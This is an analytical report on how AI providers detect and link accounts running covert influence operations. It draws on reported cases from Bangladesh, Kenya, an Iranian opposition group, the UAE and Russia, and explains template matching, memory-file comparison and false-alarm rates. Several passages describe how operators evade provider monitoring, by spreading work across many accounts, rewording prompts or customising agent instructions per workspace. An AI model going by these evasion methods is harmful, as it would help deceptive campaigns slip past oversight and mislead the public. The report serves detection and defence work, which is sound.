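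Analysts can ignore any signal that too many accounts share, which would remove the VPN exit and separate the volunteers from the manager. They can require two signals before linking two accounts, although that might fail here because the volunteer and the manager share a topic as well as an exit. Or they can require the members of a cluster to have many connections with one another, so that a single link is not enough to join two groups. But the manager's own five accounts are connected by a chain of single links, which the stricter rules would also break up.

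Accounts can also share access data because their users bought access from the same reseller. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Chinese AI companies used these services for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other traffic, according to Anthropic's statement in The Hacker News (2026). If an influence operation bought access from the same reseller, its accounts could share addresses and registration patterns with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic could justify closing all of these accounts as fraudulent, but it would need other evidence to describe them as one campaign.

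Anthropic used matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators to identify the companies behind the distillation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Anthropic also found that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. Such patterns can help separate a reseller's customers when they share accounts or addresses.

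### The overlap with "Nine-emdash Line"

OpenAI found a possible link between the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster and an earlier operation, "Nine-emdash Line". An X profile that posted one of the cluster's Trump cartoons had also posted images attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Fake profiles from "Nine-emdash Line" had previously shared the same images. OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", although it thought it strengthened the impression of a wider network promoting Chinese influence efforts on X.

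The caution makes sense, because anybody can copy a picture from a public post. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) also noted that the earlier operation's profiles resembled Spamouflage's, but found no technical links between the two. The resemblances included reused hashtags and videos, stock photographs and default usernames, which are all common among low-effort fake profiles. An analyst who treated every resemblance as a link would have merged "Tech and Tariffs", "Nine-emdash Line" and Spamouflage into one operation.

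OpenAI concluded that another set of X profiles probably belonged to the same network as the "Tech and Tariffs" profiles. Since late 2025, this second set had falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no output to trace back to an account. But they repeatedly interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" profiles and reposted a message that the cluster had written with ChatGPT. Once, profiles from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every profile that quoted it looked fake, dated from late 2025 and had few followers or none.

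Repeated interactions, one of them closely timed, are better evidence than a shared picture. But a supplier of fake reposts with two clients could produce the same interactions, and almost any new batch of fake profiles has recent creation dates and few followers. OpenAI's use of "likely" therefore seems about right.

### Identity checks and end-user identifiers

If two accounts present the same passport, a provider can link them directly, with little need for a graph of their other connections. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes an identity check that requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Businesses may have to supply registration documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks run through an outside company, Persona.

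Many customers never face these checks. OpenAI may require a check for certain products, models or features, and customers who fail it keep the access they already have. Anthropic is introducing verification for "a few use cases". An operator who only needs short comments from an ordinary chatbot may therefore never have to show a document.

A strict limit of one account per person would hinder the manager of the fake profiles, who would need four other people to lend him their identities. It would hinder a team like the one behind "Data Center Bandwagon" less, because each member could try to verify under their own name. Those identities would be genuine, so the provider would still have to discover that their owners worked together. A business check could reveal their shared employer, but only if the team registered as a company.

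Privacy promises may also limit how providers use identity data to link accounts. Anthropic tells customers that it uses the data only to confirm who they are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It does not say whether those obligations include comparing documents across accounts to find a campaign.

When a company builds an app on a provider's programming interface, identity checks on the account holder also don't cover the app's users, who may number in the thousands. OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a hash of the person's username or email address, a scrambled version that is always the same for the same input. Identifiers are optional, and developers can send a session ID for people who haven't logged in. Someone who returns in a new session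 would then look like a new user.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the identifiers let the company block one end user without shutting down the whole app. An identifier carries over to another interface or session only if the developer sends the same value again. OpenAI also relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The current rules mention blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry but not for influence operations.

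Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a comparable optional field, which the company may use to help detect abuse. *Create User Profile* describes a fuller profile, in which a developer can supply an end user's country, account status, sign-up date, and hashed name and email address. The profile can also represent a company to which the developer resells Claude. This could help Anthropic tell a reseller's customers apart, but the details are optional, and *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify them.

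These identifiers can connect sessions within one app, and might connect them across apps if the person uses the same email address and both developers hash it the same way. They are of little use when the developer runs the campaign, because the developer can invent them or leave them out. In a case that OpenAI reported in October 2024, somebody used its API to give the model a personality, show it a tweet and request a reply, then repeated the request with a different personality. The replies were apparently for hundreds of social media profiles. The operator had sent everything through a single access point, so there were no accounts to link, and OpenAI said that the ban took the whole operation offline for about ten weeks.

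## Shared prompt templates: a Bangladeshi news script and a Kenyan tweet workflow

The person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts had automated most of the work. A program named "fake_news_3.py" sent the requests through Claude's API. Every batch contained 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54006, traced the operator to Gaibandha District.

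The stories were invented and written in Bengali. They promoted the Awami League, which has been out of power since the uprising of July 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of favouring Taliban-style rule. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy, who would watch them as livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Claude can't generate images, so the image prompts probably went to another company's model. The texts passed through fixed cloud-storage folders and became audio and video, which a second script scheduled on YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

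### A hundred batches over 29 accounts

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Dividing each total by the number in a batch gives the same answer every time:

- 1,500 headlines ÷ 15 = 100 batches
- 300 stories ÷ 3 = 100 batches
- 1,500 image prompts ÷ 15 = 100 batches

An even split of 100 batches across 29 accounts would be about 3.4 batches per account. Anthropic does not say how evenly the operator spread them or how long the operation lasted.

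A volume limit per account could easily miss this operation. If a provider reviewed any account that requested more than 20 batches of articles or posts in a month, the Bangladeshi operation could have spread its 100 batches evenly across 29 accounts and kept each one far below the limit, even if it had done all the work in one month. A limit of three would catch some of the accounts, but also a large share of the provider's ordinary business customers. Adding up the volume across accounts wouldn't help much either, because 100 batches is a small job for an API that companies use to process thousands of documents. The operation stands out because 29 supposedly separate accounts all request, in Bengali, 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts.

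Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured a similar effect in the manipulation of ratings and engagement. They kept the manipulated events fixed, varied how often the same accounts took part, and scored each account. As accounts were reused more, the scores got better at separating manipulators from other users, rising from 0.500 to 0.797 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator who uses each account only a few times leaves little evidence in any one account's history.

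Distillation campaigns are easier to spot by volume. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt seems harmless on its own, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. The Bangladeshi operation was hundreds of times smaller, so detecting it depended more on its shared template.

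### How template matching works

Anthropic says it built detections around the operation's behavioural signatures. It lists the output format among the case's indicators but does not disclose how the detections work. The steps below describe a published technique for finding near-duplicate text, which engineers developed for search engines and later used to clean AI training data.

Take two invented prompts from different accounts:

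- Prompt A: "Write 50 short tweets about the electricity tariff. Sound like ordinary people. End with #LowerBills."
- Prompt B: "Write 50 short tweets about the new juice. Sound like ordinary people. Finish with #FreshStart."

The first step is to replace the parts that change with placeholders. Simple rules can find hashtags, links and dates, while a language model can mark names and topics. Without capitals and punctuation, the prompts become:

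- Prompt A: write 50 short tweets about TOPIC sound like ordinary people end with HASHTAG
- Prompt B: write 50 short tweets about TOPIC sound like ordinary people finish with HASHTAG

Dropping whole numbers as well would be a mistake here, because the number 50 is part of the template, and in the Bangladeshi case the numbers 15, 3 and 15 were probably the best clue. The textbook account in Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* suggests dropping them because they are common on web pages and are weak evidence of copying.

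Next, the computer cuts each prompt into overlapping sequences of, say, three words, such as "write 50 short", "50 short tweets" and "short tweets about". Each prompt now has 13 words and therefore 11 sequences. The prompts differ by only one word, "end" in one and "finish" in the other. That word appears in three of each prompt's sequences, so the other eight match.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

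J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| = 8 ÷ (11 + 11 − 8) = 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57

Without the placeholders, the prompts would share 6 of 20 sequences, a similarity of only 0.30.

Comparing every pair this way is impractical, since a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. A method called MinHash replaces each prompt's set of sequences with a short list of numbers that is quicker to compare. It uses a hash function, which turns any sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The computer applies the function to every sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest number.

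Prompts A and B have 14 different sequences between them, and each is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two prompts have the same minimum only if one of the 8 shared sequences receives it, so the chance of a match is 8 in 14, which is their Jaccard similarity. Stanford NLP describes repeating this 200 times with different random orderings. A and B would have the same minimum in about 114 of them.

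The computer also needs a quick way to find the prompts whose lists are worth comparing. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a project that assembled a collection of Somali web pages, used lists of 64 numbers and divided each list into 16 bands of four. Two documents become candidates if all four numbers agree in at least one band, and a computer can find such agreements by sorting the bands. For two documents with similarity s, the chance of becoming candidates is:

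P = 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶

Prompts A and B, with a similarity of 0.57, have a more than 80% chance of becoming candidates. A pair with a similarity of 0.05 has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The computer calculates the exact similarity only for the candidates and keeps the pairs above a chosen threshold.

*SomaliWeb v1* set the threshold at 0.8, and Stanford NLP suggests 0.9. Prompts A and B would fall below both thresholds because they are so short. One changed word alters at most three sequences, however long the text is. Two versions of a 300-word template that differ by one word still share 295 of 301 sequences, a similarity of 0.98. A provider that wants to catch short templates has to lower the threshold and accept more chance matches.

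These methods were mostly published as ways to remove matching text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) recommends MinHash for documents that are identical except for templated fields, and *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses it to remove formulaic articles from Wikipedia data. A provider would instead keep the matching prompts, group them into clusters and look up which accounts sent them. Its analysts would have to watch for long chains of matches, which can join unrelated prompts just as they can join unrelated accounts in an account graph.

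### What rewording does to a match

The simplest matching requires the fixed part to be identical, character for character. It takes little compute and is rarely wrong about whether two texts are the same, but a single added comma prevents a match.

Matching texts by word sequences still works after a few edits, but it quickly becomes less accurate as the edits increase. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues tested this in *RETSim* (2023) on about 400,000 pairs of texts in 41 languages. They altered up to a quarter of the words and characters and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs, then had each method search for the original. MinHash, which compares word sequences, found it 54% of the time. It did especially badly on short texts and almost stopped working when the changes were typing errors, since one wrong letter changes every sequence that contains the word.

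The alternative is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio also uses to represent meaning. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. "Sound like ordinary people" and "write the way normal folk talk" share no three-word sequence, but their embeddings should be close. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the best general-purpose embedding model found the original more than 93% of the time. A model they trained on typing errors and other small changes reached 98%.

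Those alterations were random, but an operator can have an AI model rewrite the whole instruction. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested more realistic rewording on published posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran, then planted AI-written campaigns among them so they knew exactly which channels took part. Detectors that looked for identical text failed once a campaign reworded its messages. A detector that compared meaning across languages found the loud campaigns, even translated ones, but missed the quiet ones.

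Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where every detector failed. Messages in the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those in the real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. A provider could face a milder form of this problem with its marketing customers, because many of them make similar requests.

Providers have an advantage over social networks because they can see the instruction that produced a set of tweets. The 50 tweets that a model writes will differ from one another, because the model composes each one afresh, but the instruction can stay the same for months. An operator who knows about template matching could easily vary the instruction too, and the provider would then have to rely more on the meaning of the instructions and the behaviour of the accounts.

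Embeddings can also miss a template that word sequences would catch. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a collection of image prompts, rejected MinHash, a method that compares word sequences, because it might remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. A provider looking for templates wants to find such prompts. An embedding of the full text might place the electricity prompt near other complaints about bills and the juice prompt near other advertisements. The provider could avoid this by inserting the placeholders before computing the embeddings, or by using both methods.

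Some features of a workflow stay the same even when the prompts are completely reworded. If the Bangladeshi program requires 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts, new phrasing won't change those quantities. The operator could easily change them by editing the program and possibly the scripts that process its output, but people often keep their habits. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied six months of conversations by about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their behaviour very little. These were ordinary users with no reason to hide, so the finding offers only modest support for recognising a banned operator by old habits. Anthropic expects the people behind the Bangladeshi operation to try again and is relying partly on such habits to catch them.

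### Fifty tweets at a time

In the Kenyan case, GTG-54004, one person used a single Claude account over several sessions to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI. Because the sessions all belonged to one account, Anthropic didn't need a template to connect them, but the template showed what else the operator was doing.

Many of the tweets praised Energy Cabinet Secretary Opiyo Wandayi for stopping a planned rise in electricity tariffs, with hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. According to Anthropic, the operator told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign.

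The operator decided on the political messages before using Claude, and often pasted in 50 drafted topics or tweets for Claude to make sound more human. Claude returned posts of a set length, sometimes in a small interactive page with a button to copy them all. Fake accounts and local influencers spread the messages on one platform without reaching any real audience, so Anthropic rated the operation Category One.

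The same person worked for Kenyan shops under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", and reused the political template word for word for them. In one job, Claude turned a promotional message into tweets that looked like ordinary people's posts, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to manipulate narratives. It found no evidence that the government was involved, though it thought the operation was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition.

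An alert for this template would therefore have flagged the shop advertisements as well as the election posts. Presenting advertisements as the opinions of ordinary customers is also deceptive, but it is not an attempt to sway political opinion. Many marketers also request 50 tweets at a time and publish them under their client's own name.

### What a match leaves open

A shared template is evidence of a shared workflow, but it doesn't show that the users are deceiving anybody, and it may not show that they know each other. Marketers might copy the same prompt from a blog, or use a scheduling tool that inserts the same instructions into every request. Anthropic mentions an influence operator who was building a course to teach the workflow. If the course had gone ahead, the teacher and students could have shared a template without belonging to one campaign.

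Shared templates are common in public chat records. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for them in WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. They counted a template whenever at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of the collection. The most common, with about 200,000 uses, gave a chatbot a playful personality for a gaming group. Others were used to write image prompts, format recipe ingredients or check whether a text was a job advertisement. The Bangladeshi program, with about 100 batches, would barely have met the 100-conversation threshold.

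Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains a lot of automated traffic, so 39% would be a poor estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. But similar prompts are also common in image generation. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examined 2.5 million prompts after removing exact duplicates, and about two thirds still had a similarity above 0.8 with another prompt.

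Researchers who look for coordination on social networks also find harmless groups, such as the online fandoms mentioned in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025). *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) searched for accounts that posted in synchrony and found a cluster that TikTok had since suspended, but also an apparent marketing campaign and a group promoting donation appeals for families in Gaza. Some of those accounts may have been deceptive, but synchrony alone could not establish that.

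A provider also needs evidence of purpose and concealment before it can call a template match an influence operation. In both of Anthropic's cases, the operator had described the deception in writing.

| Evidence | Bangladesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Common workflow | One program and one batch format on 29 accounts | One template across several sessions of one account |
| Political purpose | Invented stories for one party and against its rivals | Posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition |
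| Intent to deceive | The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" | The operator told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous |
| Publication | Matching videos on several platforms | Fake accounts and paid-style promotion on one platform |

An operator who left such remarks out of the prompts would be much harder to distinguish from a marketer. The provider would then have to rely on published posts, for example by checking whether a batch of 50 tweets appeared under one company's name or under 50 invented names.

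### Counting the false alarms

A provider should not close accounts on a template match alone, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200,000 accounts use a model to write social media posts in bulk. Twenty covert campaigns run 10 accounts each, for a total of 200, and innocent marketers run the other 199,800.

The provider flags any account that uses the same template as at least two others to produce large batches of casual-sounding posts. The rule finds 16 of the 20 campaigns and every account in those 16. It also flags 1% of the 199,800 innocent marketers, because they use the same scheduling tool or copied the same prompt. That is 1,998 people, or about 125 for each campaign found.

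The provider could then add a second condition, that the posts concern politics or public policy. Suppose only 5% of the flagged marketers write about these subjects. The condition would also exclude 4 of the 16 campaigns, because their prompts never mention politics openly.

| | Template only | Template and political subject |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns found, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Campaign accounts flagged | 160 | 120 |
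| Innocent marketers flagged | 1,998 | 100 |
| Innocent marketers per campaign found | 125 | 8 |
| Review time at half an hour per account | 1,079 hours | 110 hours |

The second rule makes human review feasible but misses four more campaigns than the first. Almost half the accounts it flags are still innocent, and all of those belong to people or groups that write about politics, which would include charities, trade unions and candidates' offices.

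The ratio also depends on how common campaigns are. If there were 5 campaigns instead of 20 and the first rule found 4, it would still flag about 2,000 innocent marketers, or 500 for each campaign it found. Since nobody knows the true number of campaigns, the provider has to estimate the ratio by having people investigate a random sample of the flagged accounts.

As with the graph of accounts, a second signal with a different cause would work better than a rule about subject matter. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a framework that looks for fake reviews from accounts that post at the same time and also share AI-written phrasing. A provider could similarly link accounts with matching prompts only if they also share a payment card. Marketers who merely use the same scheduling tool are unlikely to share one.

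### Review, graded responses and appeals

A wrongful ban can lock a marketer out of client work or silence a campaign group in the week of a vote. A provider that closed accounts automatically could also unintentionally suppress some opinions more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared meaning across Telegram channels, they got more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others. A movement whose members repeat the same slogans might look coordinated simply because they agree.

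The usual response is human review. A person reading the Kenyan account's prompts could consider the instruction to look spontaneous, the attacks on the opposition and the work for shops together. But a reviewer has less evidence when the prompts contain only a topic and a number of posts. More reading won't resolve such a case, so the reviewer should look for published posts or leave the account open. Reviewers also need to check their own decisions for political bias, because the list they start from may already be biased.

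The provider can also respond in stages. When Anthropic suspects resale of Claude or finds an account in a country it doesn't serve, its systems can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It doesn't say that it does the same after a template match. Such a check would seriously burden somebody with 29 accounts but inconvenience most marketers only slightly. The Kenyan operator, who had only one account, might have passed it with a genuine document.

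How long a provider can wait before acting depends on the case. The Kenyan tweets reached no real audience and the election was still a year or so away, so a few days of checking would have done little harm. Fabricated stories on the eve of a vote would justify suspending the account while someone reviews the evidence. With a network like the Bangladeshi one, the provider also has reason to act on all the accounts at once, because if it questions them one at a time, the operator can carry on with the other 28.

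Appeals are meant to correct the mistakes that remain, but neither of Anthropic's two case studies mentions an appeal. To be useful, an appeal should go to somebody who did not make the first decision, and the customer needs to know enough about the accusation to answer it. But a real operator could learn what to change from a full explanation, such as "you asked for exactly 50 tweets in this format". The provider could instead ask which client ordered the posts and where they appeared. An honest agency can normally answer that, although some contracts forbid naming clients.

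Appeals also help the provider estimate its error rate, but the estimate is probably too low. Suppose it closed the accounts of all 1,998 innocent marketers in the example, and 400 appealed and 300 won. The provider would know of 300 mistakes. The other 1,698 people would look guilty in its records, though most of them may have moved to a competitor instead of appealing.

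## Separate workspaces with one playbook: a network tied to an Iranian opposition group

In both the Bangladeshi and the Kenyan case, one person did the prompting. In the case Anthropic calls GTG-84006, several people worked separately. They shared no account infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate. The published evidence linking them comes from the standing instructions they gave an AI agent, the way they approved their work, and their employers.

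Anthropic ties the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The operation's content attacked the Iranian government and the MEK's monarchist rivals in the opposition. It also promoted a ten-point plan by Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president.

This operation impersonated a real activist. Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then talked politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The operation also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. On Instagram, it ran networks of accounts whose first posts avoided naming the MEK. The Instagram accounts posted on coordinated schedules, so the missing coordination was presumably between the operators'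 Claude accounts.

### What a memory file is

A language model by itself retains nothing from one request to the next. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a browser or a calendar. To give the agent a memory, its software saves notes in a text file and adds them to later requests. Users can write in this file, and often the agent can too.

The manager of the hundred fake profiles might keep a file that describes the nurse, the welder and the student, lists three newspapers they may quote, and bans words that sound like AI. He could then type "comments on today's story, please" and get a usable batch of comments. The request alone would look innocent, but the provider would receive the file with it.

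In GTG-84006, each workspace (a separate area of the agent platform) had its own memory files listing banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others in the operation to reuse.

Such files give a provider a lot of text to compare. If five workspaces each send 20 requests a day with the same notes attached, the provider receives 3,000 copies in a month. It can look for them with the same text-matching methods that find prompt templates. A memory file may also reveal more than a template, because it can state the purpose of the work and what the operator wants to hide.

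### From common files to a common operation

Anthropic found the same operational playbook in all the workspaces, which is strong evidence that the instructions had one source. If two people each picked 40 banned words at random from the same 400 candidates, their lists would share four words on average (40 × 40 ÷ 400). If the lists shared 35, it would be almost certain that somebody had copied. Shared mistakes, such as the same misspelt name, are even better evidence of copying. But a common source does not prove that the workspaces belonged to one operation, because an admirer of the movement could obtain the playbook and work alone.

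The approval steps are harder to explain as strangers copying the playbook. A dedicated committee approved content, and drafts went from correctors to managers. A stranger could copy the rule about sending drafts to a committee but wouldn't have access to the same committee. Anthropic doesn't say whether the same people approved work from several workspaces, which would be the most direct proof of a joint operation.

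The users also repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to the MEK's leaders. The mention of a contract suggests formal obligations, which volunteers don't usually have, though it doesn't show who the other party was. The references to leaders are weaker evidence, because supporters of any movement talk about its leaders.

The strongest evidence is that at least four of the people work for the NCRI's official media. This is largely independent of the files, since someone could download a playbook without working there. The operation also distributed its material through the NCRI's broadcast and social media outlets. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people or workspaces were involved, so the four could be nearly everyone or a small minority.

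Anthropic considers central tasking likely but could not verify how centralised the control was. If the MEK's leaders ordered the whole operation, or a media department ran it, the accounts belong to one campaign. But colleagues may instead have shared a useful setup and each decided what to do with it. They would then have an employer and a cause in common, but their work would be hard to describe as one operation.

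The group's history makes the attribution more plausible. Heydarnejad (2026), in *گزارش آنتروپیک درباره عملیات نفوذ آنلاین منتسب به مجاهدین خلق*, a Persian article about the case, writes that in April 2021 Facebook removed a network of 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups that it linked to the MEK in Albania. But this precedent can't show that any particular workspace belongs to the new operation. Heydarnejad also notes that the MEK had not responded when he wrote, a few days after Anthropic published its report.

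Aslani complained in *Responsible Statecraft's selective attack on Iran's opposition conceals Tehran's AI operations* (October 2026) that allegations of this kind overshadow the Iranian government's actions. The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts are linked.

### One doctrine file for one person's work

In another case, GTG-84002, a single person ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Anthropic linked the operation with high confidence to government officials of the United Arab Emirates. In hundreds of sessions, one master doctrine file gave the persona the same mission, which was to break up the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world.

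The work had five parts:

- about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports
- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither speech mentioned the UAE
- personal files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

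Several of these tasks can be legitimate in other settings. Lobbyists keep notes on lawmakers, and human rights groups help witnesses prepare testimony. But the doctrine file showed that all the tasks in this network served one mission.

All the sessions came from one account, so Anthropic didn't need the file to link them. The file would have mattered far more if the actor had used a separate account for each of the five tasks. A file like this is also easier to interpret than the files in GTG-84006, because someone who gives a model the same mission hundreds of times is probably pursuing it, while several people with the same instructions may or may not be working together.

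The file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, which helps with attribution but doesn't show whether the work reached them. Anthropic is inconsistent about what happened next. Its overview of trends mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, while the case study says the company can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

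### A common tool or a common operation

Anthropic says the agent platform in GTG-84006 was named "Viktor". A startup sells an agent with the same name, which Fortune (2026) describes as a virtual coworker inside a company's Slack or Microsoft Teams workspace. Anthropic doesn't say whether the network used this product, and the shared name isn't enough to show that it did.

Still, a shared platform is weak evidence that accounts are connected. Viktor advertises that more than 13,200 workspaces use it, and Slack's *Viktor* lists a Claude model among those the agent uses. If Anthropic linked accounts merely because they used this agent, it would group thousands of unrelated businesses together.

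A shared setup can be just as misleading. Suppose a marketing agency installs the same agent for 30 clients. Every workspace contains the agency's list of banned words, its review chain from writer to editor to manager, and a reminder to follow the client's contract. Unrelated clients, such as a bakery and a dentist, would then match on the instructions, approval steps and references to contracts, all of which Anthropic cites in GTG-84006.

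One way to discount common text is to weight each line by its rarity. A standard formula is:

weight = log₂(N ÷ n)

N is the number of workspaces and n is the number that contain the line. With 13,200 workspaces, a line that comes with the platform and appears in half of them has a weight of 1, while a line that appears in only three has a weight of about 12. The agency's own lines appear in 30 workspaces and still have a weight of almost 9, so the bakery and the dentist would look closely related.

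The provider therefore has to identify and remove the agency's standard text, then compare what is left, such as the approved sources, the social media accounts and the claims to promote. If three of the 30 clients still match, they may be fronts for one campaign. If none match, the accounts would have one operator but no common campaign, though the agency may still be deceiving the public for all of its clients, as the Kenyan marketer did for politicians and shops.

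A public prompt file creates a similar problem, except that no agency connects its users. Several of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report used public frameworks for AI-driven attacks, such as PentAGI, or modified versions of them. The operators ranged from state services to individuals working alone. Ready-made instructions are available for office work too. The commercial agent Viktor got a marketplace for them in April 2026, according to Product Hunt's *Viktor for Microsoft Teams* (2026).

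Changes to the files could help show whether their users work together. Copies of a public file diverge as strangers edit them separately, while files managed by one group tend to change together. If the same new banned word appears in five workspaces within a day but not in the public version, somebody probably sent it to all five. The users in GTG-84006 updated their files over time, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the updates.

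People can also work for the same operation without sharing tools. The table compares GTG-84006 with three hacking or surveillance cases from the same report.

| Case | In common | Separate | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-84006 | Agent platform and playbook; at least four people at NCRI media | Account infrastructure | One distributed operation |
| Hackers using public frameworks | Much of the software | Operators, countries and missions | Different operations |
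| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group | Approach and goals | Tools and workflows | One overall operation |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | A state case-file system | Code and staff | Two units |

The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* reports that Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two Iranian units. The units were separate teams, but both fed their findings into a case-file system called "Arman", and there was evidence that they acted on instructions from senior officials. The workspaces in GTG-84006 could likewise have had one employer but several teams that planned their own work.

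### Uniform files and customised ones

According to Anthropic, central setups of this kind meant that the people producing content "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another". Ten human writers would each interpret the same style guide differently and would need meetings or messages to stay consistent, whereas an agent receives exactly the same words every time. The setup removes many traces of contact between the people, but it leaves the provider with a long text that recurs in every workspace.

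Operators could reverse this by having an AI model write a different version of the instructions for each workspace, which would take minutes. Some hackers already automate this kind of variation. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. An influence operator would find this method harder to copy because providers don't reveal which files they recognise. The operator might suspect that a provider had recognised a file only after it closed their accounts, and even then couldn't be sure that the file was the reason.

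Memory files can also diverge unintentionally. If an agent adds its own notes, a workspace that handles Instagram will accumulate different notes from one that handles Telegram. Comparing whole files would show less similarity each month, even if both still contained the original doctrine.

An operator who customises the files for each workspace must make every correction in each version and will probably miss some. Rewording also can't remove everything the files have in common. If ten workspaces promote the same plan, send drafts to the same committee or supply the same Instagram accounts, those details will usually appear somewhere in the files or the requests, and a provider can compare them even when no two sentences match. If the operator gave each workspace its own topic, reviewers and outlets, the provider would have much less to compare and would need evidence from outside its own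 service.

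## A Russian content farm and a French advertising agency: evidence from published posts and websites

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food". The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian, and some of the resulting texts appeared under Rybar's own name on Telegram, X and its website. The main user also asked for batches of short comments in English. Investigators searched for these comments and found exact copies of many on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar.

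One prompt produced a batch of seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

On another occasion, the user pasted in an article by REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for comments on the article. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments, with a link to the article.

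### What a word-for-word match proves

Two people can independently write "Well said!", but they are very unlikely to write the same 25-word tweet. An exact copy of a long, distinctive text therefore shows that the post and the model's output have a common origin. The provider also has to check the dates, because if the post is older than the output, the user may have pasted it into the conversation.

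A common origin doesn't show who posted the tweets. The ChatGPT user could have controlled all six X accounts, sold the tweets to their owners or sent them to volunteers. The owners could also have copied them from a published list. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the accounts. The accounts also sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written.

Each of the six accounts published a different tweet, whereas people who copy a popular post all publish the same text. If six people each picked a tweet at random from a public list of seven, they would all pick different ones only about 4% of the time (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 ÷ 7⁶). Assuming OpenAI would have noticed duplicates, somebody probably handed the tweets out, though that person could have been a supplier with six customers. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could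 offer to clients, including a network of amplifiers.

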